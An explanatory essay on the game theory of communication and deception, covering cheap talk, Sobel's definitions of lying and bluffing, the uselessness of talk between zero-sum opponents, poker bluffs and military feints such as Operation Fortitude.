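# When Lying Pays: Communication and Deception in Zero-Sum and Mixed-Motive Games

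## What counts as cheap talk, a lie and a deception?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. One branch studies communication, where one player knows something and speaks, and a second player hears the message and acts on it. The speaker chooses her words to suit herself, so the main question is when they carry any information. The answer depends mostly on how far the two players want the same thing.

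Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco, that could hire her for either of two positions. One position demands high ability. The other suits someone of low ability, since an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her own ability, but Rayco starts out thinking high and low equally likely. Sally can say whatever she likes before Rayco assigns her a job. She is called the sender, Rayco is the receiver, and Rayco's 50-50 starting belief is its prior. The numbers below are payoffs, which measure how much each side values an outcome, with Sally's listed first.

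| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Here Sally has no reason to misstate her ability. If her ability is low and she claims it is high, she gets a job that will wear her out and a payoff of 0 instead of 1. So she tells the truth, and Rayco, which can work this out, believes her. When she says "my ability is low", Rayco updates its prior to a 100 percent belief that her ability is low and gives her the undemanding job. The two plans form an equilibrium because neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone, and Rayco's beliefs match what Sally does. Averaged over the two abilities, Sally gets 1.5 and Rayco gets 2.

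In the second version the demanding job pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose Rayco went on believing her. A low-ability Sally would then say "my ability is high" and collect 2 instead of 1, while Rayco got 0 instead of 3. Rayco can foresee that applicants of both kinds will make the same claim, so the claim leaves its belief that she has high ability at 50 percent. At that level, Rayco does better by giving her the undemanding job, which yields it 1.5 on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. It would have to be more than 75 percent sure of high ability before it switched, and nothing Sally says can make it that sure. A high-ability Sally does worst, getting 0 in a job that both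 sides would rather she did not have. She can't talk her way out of it, because a low-ability applicant could say the same things.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it exactly when it is true. Both of Sally's possible statements are self-signaling in the first game, but neither is in the second.

Even the first game has an equilibrium without communication. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, she has no reason to make her words depend on her ability, and if they don't, Rayco is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game of this kind has one. In the first game it hurts both sides because Rayco always assigns the undemanding job. Sally's average payoff falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and Rayco's from 2 to 1.5. Farrell and Rabin think the babbling equilibrium is absurd in that game. They argue that people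 who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The mathematics doesn't require this, though. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as Rayco understood the code.

### From common interest to pure conflict

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty to show how players' interests can conflict, coincide or do both. The two men are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they do not, one man's gain is the other's loss and the game is zero-sum. If both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, they rank the outcomes the same way and the game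 is one of common interest. In a third version, both gain by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another. Schelling called such games mixed-motive because each player is partly the other's partner and partly his competitor. Wars, strikes and negotiations are mixed-motive games, and Schelling treated zero-sum and common-interest games as the limiting cases.

*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out two well-established results about cheap talk at those limits. Whenever the two players rank the receiver's actions alike, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling.

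Sally's first game is a common-interest game, because she and Rayco agree on which job she should have whatever her ability. The second is mixed-motive, because they agree only if she is able. Talk fails completely in the second game even though it is far from zero-sum, so some overlap of interest is evidently not enough. The sender's preferences must also vary with the facts, and Sally's don't in the second table. In a milder conflict, where Sally wants Rayco to think her only somewhat abler than she is, vague statements can still be credible.

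### Talk, signals and evidence

Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Speaking does not itself change Sally's payoff, her words don't commit her to anything, and Rayco cannot check them. Talk still affects payoffs through the receiver's response, and in the first game it decides which job Sally gets.

Where talk cannot inform Rayco, Sally might still be able to do so with a costly signal or verifiable evidence. A costly signal is an action whose cost depends on what the sender knows. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, an able person finds a course of education worth completing and a less able one does not. Verifiable evidence, such as a certified test result, is something Sally can show or withhold but cannot forge. Wolitzky explains that a cheap talker can choose from the same messages whatever the truth is, whereas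 the evidence a sender can produce depends on the facts.

Sally's ability is already fixed when she speaks. When people talk about what they are going to do, the listener must also ask whether they will still want to do it once they think they are believed. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together. Susan says she is going to a particular restaurant. Her message is self-signaling because she would not want Roberto to believe it if she were going somewhere else. It is also what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, because once she thinks Roberto believes her, she will want to go there to meet him.

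A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has neither property. In their version, Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort in a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan wants Roberto to expect hard work from her whatever she plans to do, and even if he believes her, she still gains a point by slacking. Roberto also does better with low effort, whether or not he believes her.

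A promise with only one of these properties is harder to judge. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, while a lone stag hunter gets 0. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because, if her partner believes it, a hunter gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But she would want her partner to believe it even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 rather than 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help considerably in getting both hunters to hunt stag.

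### Lying, deceiving, damaging, bluffing

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) distinguishes lying from deceiving by how much an observer must know to apply each word, although people use the two interchangeably in everyday speech.

Whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning and what the sender believes, not on how the receiver interprets it. The accepted meaning is that the true state of the world lies in some set of possibilities. The message is a lie if the sender knows the state is outside that set. It is true if the state is in the set, and the whole truth if it is the only state in the set.

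Deception does require a model of the receiver. A message is deceptive if it leaves his beliefs further from the truth than another message the sender could have sent. With two possible states, such as high and low ability, "further from the truth" means a lower probability on the true one. A message damages the receiver if some other message would have led him to an action with a higher payoff for him in the true state. A bluff is a deceptive message or action that benefits the sender.

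The terms "lie", "deception", "damage" and "bluff" all apply at once in the second game if Rayco is credulous and takes applicants literally. A low-ability Sally who says "my ability is high" tells a lie. She also deceives Rayco, which now puts probability 0 on the truth instead of the 1 it would have assigned after an honest answer. The lie damages Rayco, which gets 0 instead of 3, and it is a bluff because Sally gets 2 instead of 1. With a less trusting receiver, the four terms don't always apply together.

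**Expected exaggeration.** With the payoffs in the first table, applicants might customarily exaggerate, so that those of low ability say "my ability is high" and those of high ability say "my ability is outstanding". A low-ability Sally who follows this custom is lying, by the accepted meaning of her words. But Rayco knows the custom, so her message raises its belief that her ability is low from 50 percent to certainty. No other message could have brought Rayco closer to the truth, so she has not deceived it. Sobel's everyday example is a letter of recommendation whose readers discount the praise. The custom depends on the payoffs in the first table. With those in the second, low-ability applicants would call themselves outstanding too.

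**Deception without a lie.** If a random half of the applicants in the second table receive a certified test result showing their ability, the able ones who have a certificate will show it. A low-ability Sally who has one keeps it to herself and says, truthfully, that she is pleased to be there. On average, one in four applicants shows a certificate. Of the other three, one is able but has no certificate and two have low ability, so Rayco puts a probability of two thirds on Sally's ability being low. Had she shown her result, that probability would have been 1. She has deceived Rayco without saying anything false, even though its belief is now closer to the truth than its prior of one half. This still counts as deception because Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, not with the receiver's prior belief. The deception doesn't harm Rayco, because at two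 thirds it still assigns her the undemanding job, which is the right one.

*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) discusses a real case from advertising, Kellogg's claim that children who ate its Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20 percent more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The US Federal Trade Commission argued that the claim was not literally false but was misleading, because half the subjects in the study behind it had shown no increase in attentiveness.

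When Rayco ignores all claims in the second game, a low-ability Sally who says "my ability is high" is lying, but Rayco's estimate stays at 50 percent, as it would if she had confessed. Her message cannot have deceived or damaged Rayco, because Rayco is equally wrong about her whatever she says. But in the first game, a Rayco that never listens gives up half a point on average. Sobel observes that a receiver who can be deceived may also benefit from communication.

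Sobel's definition allows a perfectly rational receiver to be deceived. Some economists define deception in a way that rules this out. For Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel cites, it means inducing beliefs that do not fit the equilibrium and exploiting them. Suppose, in the second game, that Rayco starts out 80 percent confident that an applicant has high ability, and that taking an interview coaching course takes half a point off any applicant's payoff. Everyone takes the course, because Rayco would assume that anyone who skipped it had low ability. Rayco gives coached applicants the demanding job, because 80 percent is above the 75 percent it needs. A low-ability Sally nets 1.5 this way instead of 1. Rayco puts only a 20 percent probability on her having low ability, when it would have put 100 percent on it had she skipped the course, and it gets 0 instead of 3. Rayco has still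 reasoned correctly, since 80 percent of the coached applicants do have high ability.

Sally's coaching is also a bluff by Sobel's formal test, under which a sender is bluffing if she would have acted differently had the receiver known the facts. If Rayco knew Sally's ability was low, the coaching would lose her half a point and gain her nothing. Words alone never meet this test in equilibrium, because a receiver who already knows the facts would respond the same way to any sentence. Sobel's standard example is a large poker bet on a poor hand, where the bluffer has money at stake.

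With more than two states, "further from the truth" becomes ambiguous. Sobel's 2019 definition calls a message *m* deceptive if, for some other message *n* that leaves the truth possible,

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (a belief that rules out the truth),

with *p* at least 0 and less than 1. The true state then loses ground to the false ones. This treats every false state alike, so a near miss counts for no more than a wild error, which seems wrong for a buyer deciding how much of something to purchase. In the 2023 work Sobel accordingly offers a family of definitions, each paired with the class of receiver's preferences for which the more deceptive belief is also the more damaging one. Which of them is appropriate depends on the decision the receiver faces.

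### Does a lie need an intention to deceive?

If Rayco always ignores what applicants say, many philosophers would say that Sally isn't lying when she falsely claims high ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying requires the speaker to intend the other person to believe the false statement. Sally can hardly intend Rayco to believe her when she knows that's impossible.

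According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, the default view was long that lying requires an intention to deceive, but the last two decades have seen a considerable shift away from it. The main reason is the bald-faced lie. In an example by the philosopher Thomas Carson, a dean has conclusive proof that a student cheated, but punishes only students who confess. The student knows this and says "I did not cheat". He seems to be lying, even though he deceives nobody and has no hope of doing so.

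Sobel leaves intention out of his definition of a lie so that he can judge whether a statement is truthful without first working out how its audience will interpret it. He has separate terms for interpretation and for consequences. He also cites an experiment by the linguists Coleman and Kay, who asked people to rate eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features made people more likely to call the statement a lie, and the speaker's disbelief mattered most. This supports putting disbelief at the centre of the definition, but it doesn't show that intention is irrelevant to ordinary usage. Sobel accepts that his definition has some odd results, such as typically counting ironic remarks as lies.

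## Why does talk carry no useful information between pure opponents?

Wolitzky shows that in zero-sum games, talk leaves both players with the payoffs they would have had from babbling. The proof is short, and a variant of Rayco's hiring problem can illustrate it. Suppose Rayco cannot speak to Sally and has to ask Nora, who used to employ Sally and now runs a competing firm. Nora knows Sally's ability, and she loses whatever Rayco gains by placing Sally well. Rayco's payoffs are the same as before, and Nora's, listed first, are their negatives.

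| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |

If Nora said nothing, Rayco would give Sally the undemanding job and get 1.5 on average. If Rayco believes Nora, she will call an able Sally "low" and a less able one "high", so Sally will get the wrong job every time and Rayco will get 0. If Rayco instead did the opposite of what Nora's report suggested, she would tell the truth and Rayco would get 0 again.

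### The proof

In the general game, the state is whatever fact the sender knows and the receiver does not. Let v be the most the receiver could expect if he heard nothing at all:

v = the largest value, over his actions *a*, of E[u(*a*, state)]

Here u is the receiver's payoff and E is the average over the states, weighted by his prior. For Rayco, v is 1.5.

The receiver can always secure v. He picks the action that was best before anyone spoke and takes it whatever he hears.

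The sender can also keep the receiver from averaging more than v by sending the same message in every state (babbling), because he then has to act without any information. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, prove both bounds for every cheap-talk game of this kind, whether or not it is zero-sum. In most of those games, the sender doesn't want to hold the receiver to v, because she would suffer too. In a zero-sum game, his loss is her gain, so babbling guarantees her −v.

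In equilibrium, each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone, which is v for the receiver and −v for the sender. Since their payoffs add up to zero, the receiver can't get more than v without pushing the sender below −v. So the receiver gets exactly v in every equilibrium.

It follows that an action that was best for the receiver before any message is still a best choice after every message the sender actually sends. Used every time, that action gives the receiver v on average. If another action were strictly better after one of those messages, the receiver could switch to it on hearing that message, keep to the old action otherwise, and average more than v, which would contradict the result just proved.

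Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that if the receiver could do better by responding to the message, his response would by definition make the sender worse off. The proof also relies on the fact that the sender can prevent this by babbling.

### What a message can still carry

Crawford says that a message between pure opponents cannot convey any "useful information". Messages can still correlate with the facts, as long as they never improve a decision. Suppose Nora names Sally's true ability 70 percent of the time, whether it is high or low. When she says "high", Rayco's belief that Sally has high ability rises from 50 to 70 percent. But Rayco prefers the demanding job only above 75 percent, so it assigns the undemanding one and expects a payoff of 0.9. When Nora says "low", Rayco assigns the same job and expects 2.1. Its average payoff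 is 1.5, the same as if she had said nothing.

Nora's statements can even deceive Rayco in Sobel's sense. If Sally's ability is low and Nora says "high", Rayco's belief ends up further from the truth than if she had said "low". But the false statement does no damage, and Nora gains nothing by it.

Nora can be right anywhere between 25 and 75 percent of the time without doing worse. If she were right 80 percent of the time, Rayco would start giving Sally the demanding job whenever Nora said "high", and its average payoff would rise to 1.6 at Nora's expense. If she were right less than 25 percent of the time, Rayco could gain by assuming the opposite of what she said.

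Nora's messages can carry information about Sally's ability only if Rayco clearly prefers one job. If Rayco's prior probability that Sally has high ability were exactly 75 percent, the two jobs would be equally good, each worth 0.75. Both would have to remain best after every message, but any change in Rayco's belief would make one better than the other. Nora's messages would therefore have to be unrelated to Sally's ability.

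### Announcing what one is going to do

The same reasoning applies to talk about intentions. In later work on lying, Crawford used a lopsided version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The sender chooses U or D, and the receiver chooses L or R. The sender earns *a* for U against L, 1 for D against R, and 0 otherwise, and the receiver loses whatever the sender earns. With *a* = 1.5, the payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first.

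| | Receiver plays L | Receiver plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Sender plays U | 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |
| Sender plays D | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Before they choose, the sender announces which move she intends to make.

Leave the announcement aside for a moment. If the sender plays U with probability *p*, the receiver expects to lose 1.5*p* by playing L and 1 − *p* by playing R. He will pick the smaller loss, so she does best to make the two equal:

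1.5*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 0.4

She then expects 0.6 whichever he picks. The receiver reasons the same way and plays L with probability 0.4, so that U and D each earn her 0.6. For any positive *a*, she plays U and he plays L with probability 1/(1 + *a*), and she expects *a*/(1 + *a*). A bigger prize for U makes her play it less often, only a quarter of the time at *a* = 3, because the receiver guards against it more.

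The announcement doesn't change the payoffs, so the sender can still secure 0.6 by mixing in these proportions, and the receiver can still hold her to 0.6 by mixing in his. The game still has only this one equilibrium, so she plays U with probability 0.4 whether she has said "I will play U" or "I will play D".

Unlike Nora, this sender cannot make her announcement informative without lowering her payoff, because L and R are equally good for the receiver and any change in how often she plays U after announcing it would tell him which to choose. If she played U half the time, he would choose R, and she would earn 0.5 instead of 0.6. If she played U only 30 percent of the time, he would choose L, and she would earn 0.45.

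Her announcements also fail both of Farrell and Rabin's tests for talk about plans. A receiver who believed "I will play U" would play R, which would give her a reason to play D, so the announcement is not self-committing. It is not self-signaling either, since she wants him to believe it only when it is false. A receiver who trusted her would lose 1.5 each time she announced D and played U. Crawford later studied what happens when some receivers are that credulous.

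### What a lie is worth

In equilibrium, a lie neither helps nor hurts the sender, whatever the facts are. If she sent any one message in every state, the receiver would get exactly v on average. He could not get more, because the message would tell him nothing, and he could not get less, because she would then prefer sending it to playing her equilibrium strategy. If some other message would leave him worse off in a particular state, she could send that message in that state and the original one in all the others, which would push his average below v. Equilibrium rules out such a gain for her, so in each state every available message leads to the same payoffs.

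Rayco reaches this point by giving Sally the undemanding job whatever Nora says, so Nora has no reason to prefer telling the truth to lying.

A fixed habit, however, would hurt Nora if Rayco knew about it. If she always told the truth, Rayco would get 2 on average instead of 1.5, and she would lose the extra half point. She would lose just as much if she always lied, since Rayco would only have to reverse what she said.

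The theory therefore hardly restricts how often opponents lie, and it doesn't predict that they always do. In Nora's case, any rate from 25 to 75 percent is consistent with the theory. In the matching game, a sender who always announces U breaks her word 60 percent of the time and one who always announces D breaks it 40 percent of the time, yet both earn 0.6. Counting lies is therefore a poor test of the theory, and a better one is whether receivers' decisions improve or worsen when they can hear the sender.

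### Language, commitment and repetition

Farrell and Rabin's objection to babbling in Sally's first game relied on the players' shared language, which might help opponents too. Crawford describes a test by Farrell, called neologism-proofness, that makes this idea precise. Suppose the sender unexpectedly says that the state lies in some set. The receiver should believe her if she would gain from being believed in every state in that set and in no others. An equilibrium fails the test if the sender could make such a credible statement.

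Between pure opponents, babbling always passes the test. If the receiver believed the sender's claim that the state was in a given set, he would choose the best action for that set. Averaged over the states in the set, this action would serve him at least as well as the one he would otherwise have taken, so it would serve her no better. She therefore cannot gain in every state in the set, and the receiver never finds a reassuring reason for her to want him to believe her.

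Neither player in a zero-sum game would benefit from being able to make binding commitments, either. Wolitzky notes that, in general, more outcomes become possible if the receiver can commit to a rule for responding to messages, or the sender to a rule for choosing them. But when the players are pure opponents, the sender could still babble if the receiver committed, and the receiver could still ignore her messages if she committed.

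Repeated play gives the sender a reputation to lose, but the threat of losing it doesn't keep a pure opponent honest. Kivinen and Kuzmics discuss a strategy they trace to the saying "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." The expert tells the truth, and if the decision-maker catches her in a lie, he ignores her from then on. The prospect of being ignored can keep her honest when their interests partly agree and both are patient. But Nora would rather be ignored, because she averages −1.5 when Rayco ignores her and gets −2 when she is honest and Rayco acts on what she says.

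### The five premises

The argument assumes that there are exactly two parties with exactly opposed interests, that messages do not directly affect either party's payoff, that both parties play equilibrium strategies, and that their opposition is common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each party knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The argument requires exactly two players. In a three-player game whose payoffs add up to zero, two players may still gain by sharing information with each other while the third loses.

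Exact opposition requires more than opposite rankings of the outcomes. Wolitzky points out that the result fails if the players rank the receiver's actions in opposite orders but differ in how strongly they prefer one to another. In a constructed example, a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, and the receiver can either open a door or settle. If he opens the right door he gets the prize, and if he opens the wrong one the sender gets it. Settling gives each of them 7 on a good day and 3 on a bad one. The sender knows where the prize is and what kind of day it is, while the receiver thinks all four combinations of door and day are equally likely.

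The receiver always prefers the right door to settling and settling to the wrong door, and the sender's order is always the reverse. Yet both prefer a settlement worth 7 to a blind guess, which is worth 5 to each, and both prefer the guess to a settlement worth 3. So the sender can truthfully say whether the day is good (a settlement is worth 7) or bad (it is worth 3) without revealing the right door, and the receiver can believe her. He settles on good days and picks a door at random on bad ones. Each averages 6, against 5 without the message. A measure of common interest based only on rankings would put this game at zero, but the game is not constant-sum, because the payoffs total 10 when he opens a door and 14 or 6 when they settle.

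A sender can do better by telling the truth if she is penalized for lying. Suppose Nora has to answer Rayco's question, and a court fines her 4 for a false answer. Lying would save her 3 if Sally has low ability and 1 if Sally is able, so she tells the truth and Rayco gets 2. Since the fine doesn't go to Rayco, the payoffs no longer add up to zero. The proof also doesn't cover poker bets, because players risk money to make them.

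Equilibrium play matters because each player's guarantee is only a minimum, and either may do better if the other makes mistakes. Rayco can secure 1.5 whatever Nora does, and Nora can hold Rayco to 1.5 whatever it does. If Rayco trusts Nora, it gives up its guaranteed 1.5, and if Nora is predictably honest, she loses half a point. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. If that is true of opponents, both players have mistakes to exploit.

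The last premise fails when the receiver is unsure whether the sender is a friend or a rival. Suppose four in five of the people Rayco might ask are friends who want it to place Sally well and tell the truth, while the fifth is a rival like Nora who lies. Rayco cannot tell them apart. A report of high ability is then right 80 percent of the time, which is enough for Rayco to act on it. Doing so earns Rayco 1.6 on average, slightly more than it would get by ignoring everyone. But whenever it asks a rival, it gets 0 and the rival gains 1.5 by passing for a friend. Kivinen and Kuzmics cite a 1985 model of Sobel's in which the sender's interests may also be either aligned with the receiver's or opposed to them.

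Even when Rayco knows that Nora is a rival, her beliefs about Rayco also matter. If she wrongly thinks Rayco takes her for a friend, she will lie every time, and Rayco can get a payoff of 2 by acting on the opposite of what she says.

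## Why, then, do bluffs and feints succeed in zero-sum contests?

Poker players bluff and generals stage false attacks, and both often fool opponents who know they are facing an adversary. This is compatible with the proof that talk is useless between pure opponents, because the proof covers only messages that don't themselves affect the payoffs, sent between players who both reason correctly. A poker bluff puts money at risk, a feint uses up troops, and some listeners believe claims they have no good reason to trust.

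### Betting on a losing hand

Suppose the pot holds 1. The bettor looks at her hand, which is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. Her opponent, the caller, knows those odds but can't see the hand. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet 1. If she bets, he can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 of his own, and then the better hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve this game for any pot size, bet size, and probability of a winning hand.

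She should always bet when she holds a winner, so her only decision is what to do with a loser. The table shows her average winnings if each player follows a fixed habit.

| | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor bets only winners | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bettor bets every hand | 1 | 0.5 |

If the caller knows that she bets only winners, he folds and she averages 0.5, which is what she would get if nobody could bet. If he knows that she bets every hand, he calls and she also averages 0.5. But if she bets every winner and half her losers, she averages 0.75 whatever he does. He can hold her to 0.75 by calling half of her bets.

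The extra quarter comes from her winning hands. Because she sometimes bluffs, he has to call sometimes, so a winning hand earns her 1.5 on average instead of 1. Her bluffs average 0, the same as checking, because betting a losing hand wins the pot of 1 half the time and loses 1 the other half.

In every four hands she bets three times on average, twice with a winner and once with a loser. A caller who sees a bet therefore believes that she has a winner with probability two thirds, and over many hands he is right. Yet each bluff is deceptive in Sobel's sense. When she holds a loser, a check would have told the caller so for certain, while the bet leaves him giving the truth a probability of only one third:

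belief after a bet = 1/3 × (certainty that she has a loser) + 2/3 × (certainty that she has a winner)

This matches Sobel's definition, with *p* equal to one third. It also passes his formal test for a bluff, since she would never bet a losing hand against someone who could see her cards. It isn't a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning. Sobel notes that when a player with private information randomizes her actions in a zero-sum game and her opponent sees which one she takes, the equilibrium is typically deceptive.

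What makes this possible is the money. For a bet of *b* into a pot of 1, Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas tell her to bet her losers with probability *b*/(1 + *b*) and tell him to fold with the same probability. Her average is then

(1 + 2*b*) / (2 + 2*b*)

which comes to 0.55 for a bet of 0.1, 0.75 for a bet of 1 and 0.875 for a bet of 3. As the bet shrinks towards zero, her average falls back to 0.5. A bet of nothing would be cheap talk, and it would earn what cheap talk earns.

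*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same rules, with the example of a player who seems to have the winning hand only a quarter of the time. When she bets the size of the pot, her opponent should still call half the time, but she should bluff with only one in six of her losing hands, so that a third of her bets are again bluffs.

Further rounds of betting help her even more. Suppose that if he calls the first bet, she can bet again, this time 3 into a pot of 3. Ferguson and Ferguson show that when winners and losers are equally likely, he should always fold to the first bet. Calling would cost him 1, and because she can bet again, he could expect to get back only a quarter of the pot of 3, or 0.75. So she takes the original pot with every hand, although half of her hands are losers.

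Poker is therefore good evidence that deception can be profitable in a zero-sum contest. The bluffer profits even though the caller makes no mistake and knows how often she bluffs. The only premise that poker doesn't satisfy is that messages don't change the payoffs.

### Feints

Before invading German-occupied France at Normandy in 1944, the Allies ran a deception called Operation Fortitude to keep the German command expecting a landing at Calais, the more obvious target. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) describes the operation. The Allies invented a US army group under General George Patton and gave it plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks near Dover, rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary and a great deal of coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept. They fed false information to known enemy agents and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. When the invasion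 came, the German high command mistook the Normandy landings for a diversion and left nineteen divisions at Calais.

In Hendricks and McAfee's model, an attacker divides one unit of force between two places. Only she knows which place matters more. The defender can't see how she has divided her force, but he receives a signal pointing to one of the places. The more force she sends to a place, the more likely the signal is to point there, and it always does if she sends everything there. He then divides his own unit of force between the two places. Her payoff is the amount by which her force exceeds his at each place, weighted by how much that place matters.

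The results are easiest to see when only one place matters and the defender cares only about averages. Let *x* be the share of the attacker's force that she sends to the real target, and *p*(*x*) the probability that the signal points to it. If *p*(*x*) = *x*, a defender who sends everything where the signal points will have as much force at the target, on average, as the attacker does, so the attacker gains nothing however she divides her force. The two kinds of equilibrium lie on either side of this case.

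**Noisy signals.** Suppose the signal is less accurate than that, so a small diversion can blur it. If, for example, *p*(*x*) = ½ + 4(*x* − ½)³, the attacker does best to send 79 percent of her force to the real target and 21 percent to the other place. The signal then points to the target 60 percent of the time, so the defender is right to follow it, but the attacker still has an average advantage of 0.19. If she had sent everything to the target, the signal would have revealed it and the defender would have matched her. In this kind of equilibrium the attacker always feints, but the feint is small and succeeds only some of the time.

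**Revealing signals.** A small feint barely affects a more accurate signal. A large feint works no better if the attacker always uses one, because the defender will learn to go where the signal doesn't point. The attacker therefore has to be unpredictable. Suppose *p*(*x*) = 4*x*³ when she sends less than half her force to the target, with the mirror image of that curve when she sends more. She then sends everything to the target 42 percent of the time. The rest of the time, she attacks it with a third of her force and uses the other two thirds as a diversion. The defender sends 89 percent of his force where the signal points, and the attacker's advantage is 0.11 either way.

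In this second example, the signal points to the real target exactly half the time, so the defender learns nothing from it. He still has to respond to it, because if he ignored it, the attacker would stop wasting troops on diversions and send them all to the target, and the signal would then be worth following. Hendricks and McAfee therefore find no babbling equilibrium. Babbling can persist in cheap talk because a sender who is ignored loses nothing by continuing to talk, but feints use troops that an ignored attacker would rather send to the target.

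Against a defender like this one, the attacker benefits from more noise if the signal is already noisy. As the signal approaches pure noise, her advantage rises towards 0.5, which is what she would get by attacking unseen with her whole force while the defender guessed. If the signal is revealing, she prefers it to be more accurate, because a smaller diversion is then enough to make it point to the wrong place. As it approaches perfect accuracy about which place has the larger force, her advantage rises towards 0.25.

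The attacker therefore does better by feinting than by attacking openly, but she would do better still if nobody were watching her. In poker, by contrast, the chance to bluff earns the bettor more than she would get if neither player could bet.

Sobel classifies the feints in this model as bluffs that are both deceptive and damaging, but not as lies, because the signals have no accepted meaning. Noise in the signals does not by itself get around the impossibility proof, which would still hold if sending them didn't affect payoffs. As in poker, signals do affect payoffs here, because troops sent to the wrong place can't join the real attack. The published model also isn't exactly zero-sum, because the defender's payoff depends only on where he puts his own force. An earlier version was strictly zero-sum and gave similar results.

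Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, doubts that this explains Fortitude. Plywood and rubber cost little compared with an army, so he thinks the deception was closer to cheap talk than to a large diversion of force. That seems fair for the inflatable tanks and radio traffic, but less so for the bombs.

Crawford also objects that the analysis treats Normandy and Calais alike. He asks why, if a feint had a fair chance of working, the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais, which was easier to attack and the bigger prize. Hendricks and McAfee report that letting the payoffs differ between the two places in the earlier version of their model had no qualitative effect. The attacker still chose her target at random, which doesn't answer Crawford because he thinks an explanation should not leave the choice to chance.

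He still doubts that the two sides would know as much about each other as the equilibrium requires. It can depend on a delicate balance of probabilities that varies with the details of the signal, and each side has to trust the other to find it, which is hard for commanders who will face the situation only once.

### Opponents who believe what they hear

Crawford's own explanation keeps the messages free and perfectly clear but changes the assumptions about the players. He uses the lopsided matching game in which announcements were worthless. The sender now attacks either Calais or Normandy, and the receiver defends one of them. The sender gets 1.4 for attacking an undefended Calais and 1 for attacking an undefended Normandy, so in equilibrium she averages 0.58 whatever she announces.

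Crawford calls some of his players Mortals, after Puck's line in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, "Lord, what fools these mortals be!" Mortals follow fixed rules they could reach in a few steps of reasoning. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes her. A slightly more cunning sender lies to fool that receiver, and a more cunning receiver expects the lie and reverses it. The next sender tells the truth to fool *him*, and so on. However far this goes, each Mortal sender is either a Truthteller or a Liar, and each Mortal receiver is either a Believer or an Inverter. All the Mortal senders attack Calais. Those who reason about the receiver choose it because they expect to fool him and it is the larger prize.

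In *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) defends this starting point by arguing that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first try to understand its literal meaning and only then consider why someone would send it. He describes the direct evidence for this as limited.

The remaining players are Sophisticated. They can't tell which type they are facing, but they know how common each type is and play their best response to the mixture. The shares below are invented, but as in Crawford's illustration, Liars outnumber Truthtellers three to one, and Believers outnumber Inverters by the same ratio.

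| Type | Share of that role | Behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthteller | 20% | Announces Calais, attacks Calais | 0.21 |
| Liar | 60% | Announces Normandy, attacks Calais | 0.63 |
| Sophisticated sender | 20% | Announces Calais, attacks Normandy | 0.85 |
| Believer | 45% | Defends the place announced | −1.04 |
| Inverter | 15% | Defends the other place | −0.28 |
| Sophisticated receiver | 40% | Always defends Calais | −0.20 |

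A Sophisticated receiver who hears "Normandy" knows that he is facing a Liar, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", the sender is equally likely to be a Truthteller, who will attack Calais, or a Sophisticated sender, who will attack Normandy. He would lose 1.4 by leaving Calais open to the Truthteller but only 1 by leaving Normandy open to the Sophisticated sender, so he defends Calais again. The Sophisticated sender beats him whenever they meet, without misleading him about the odds.

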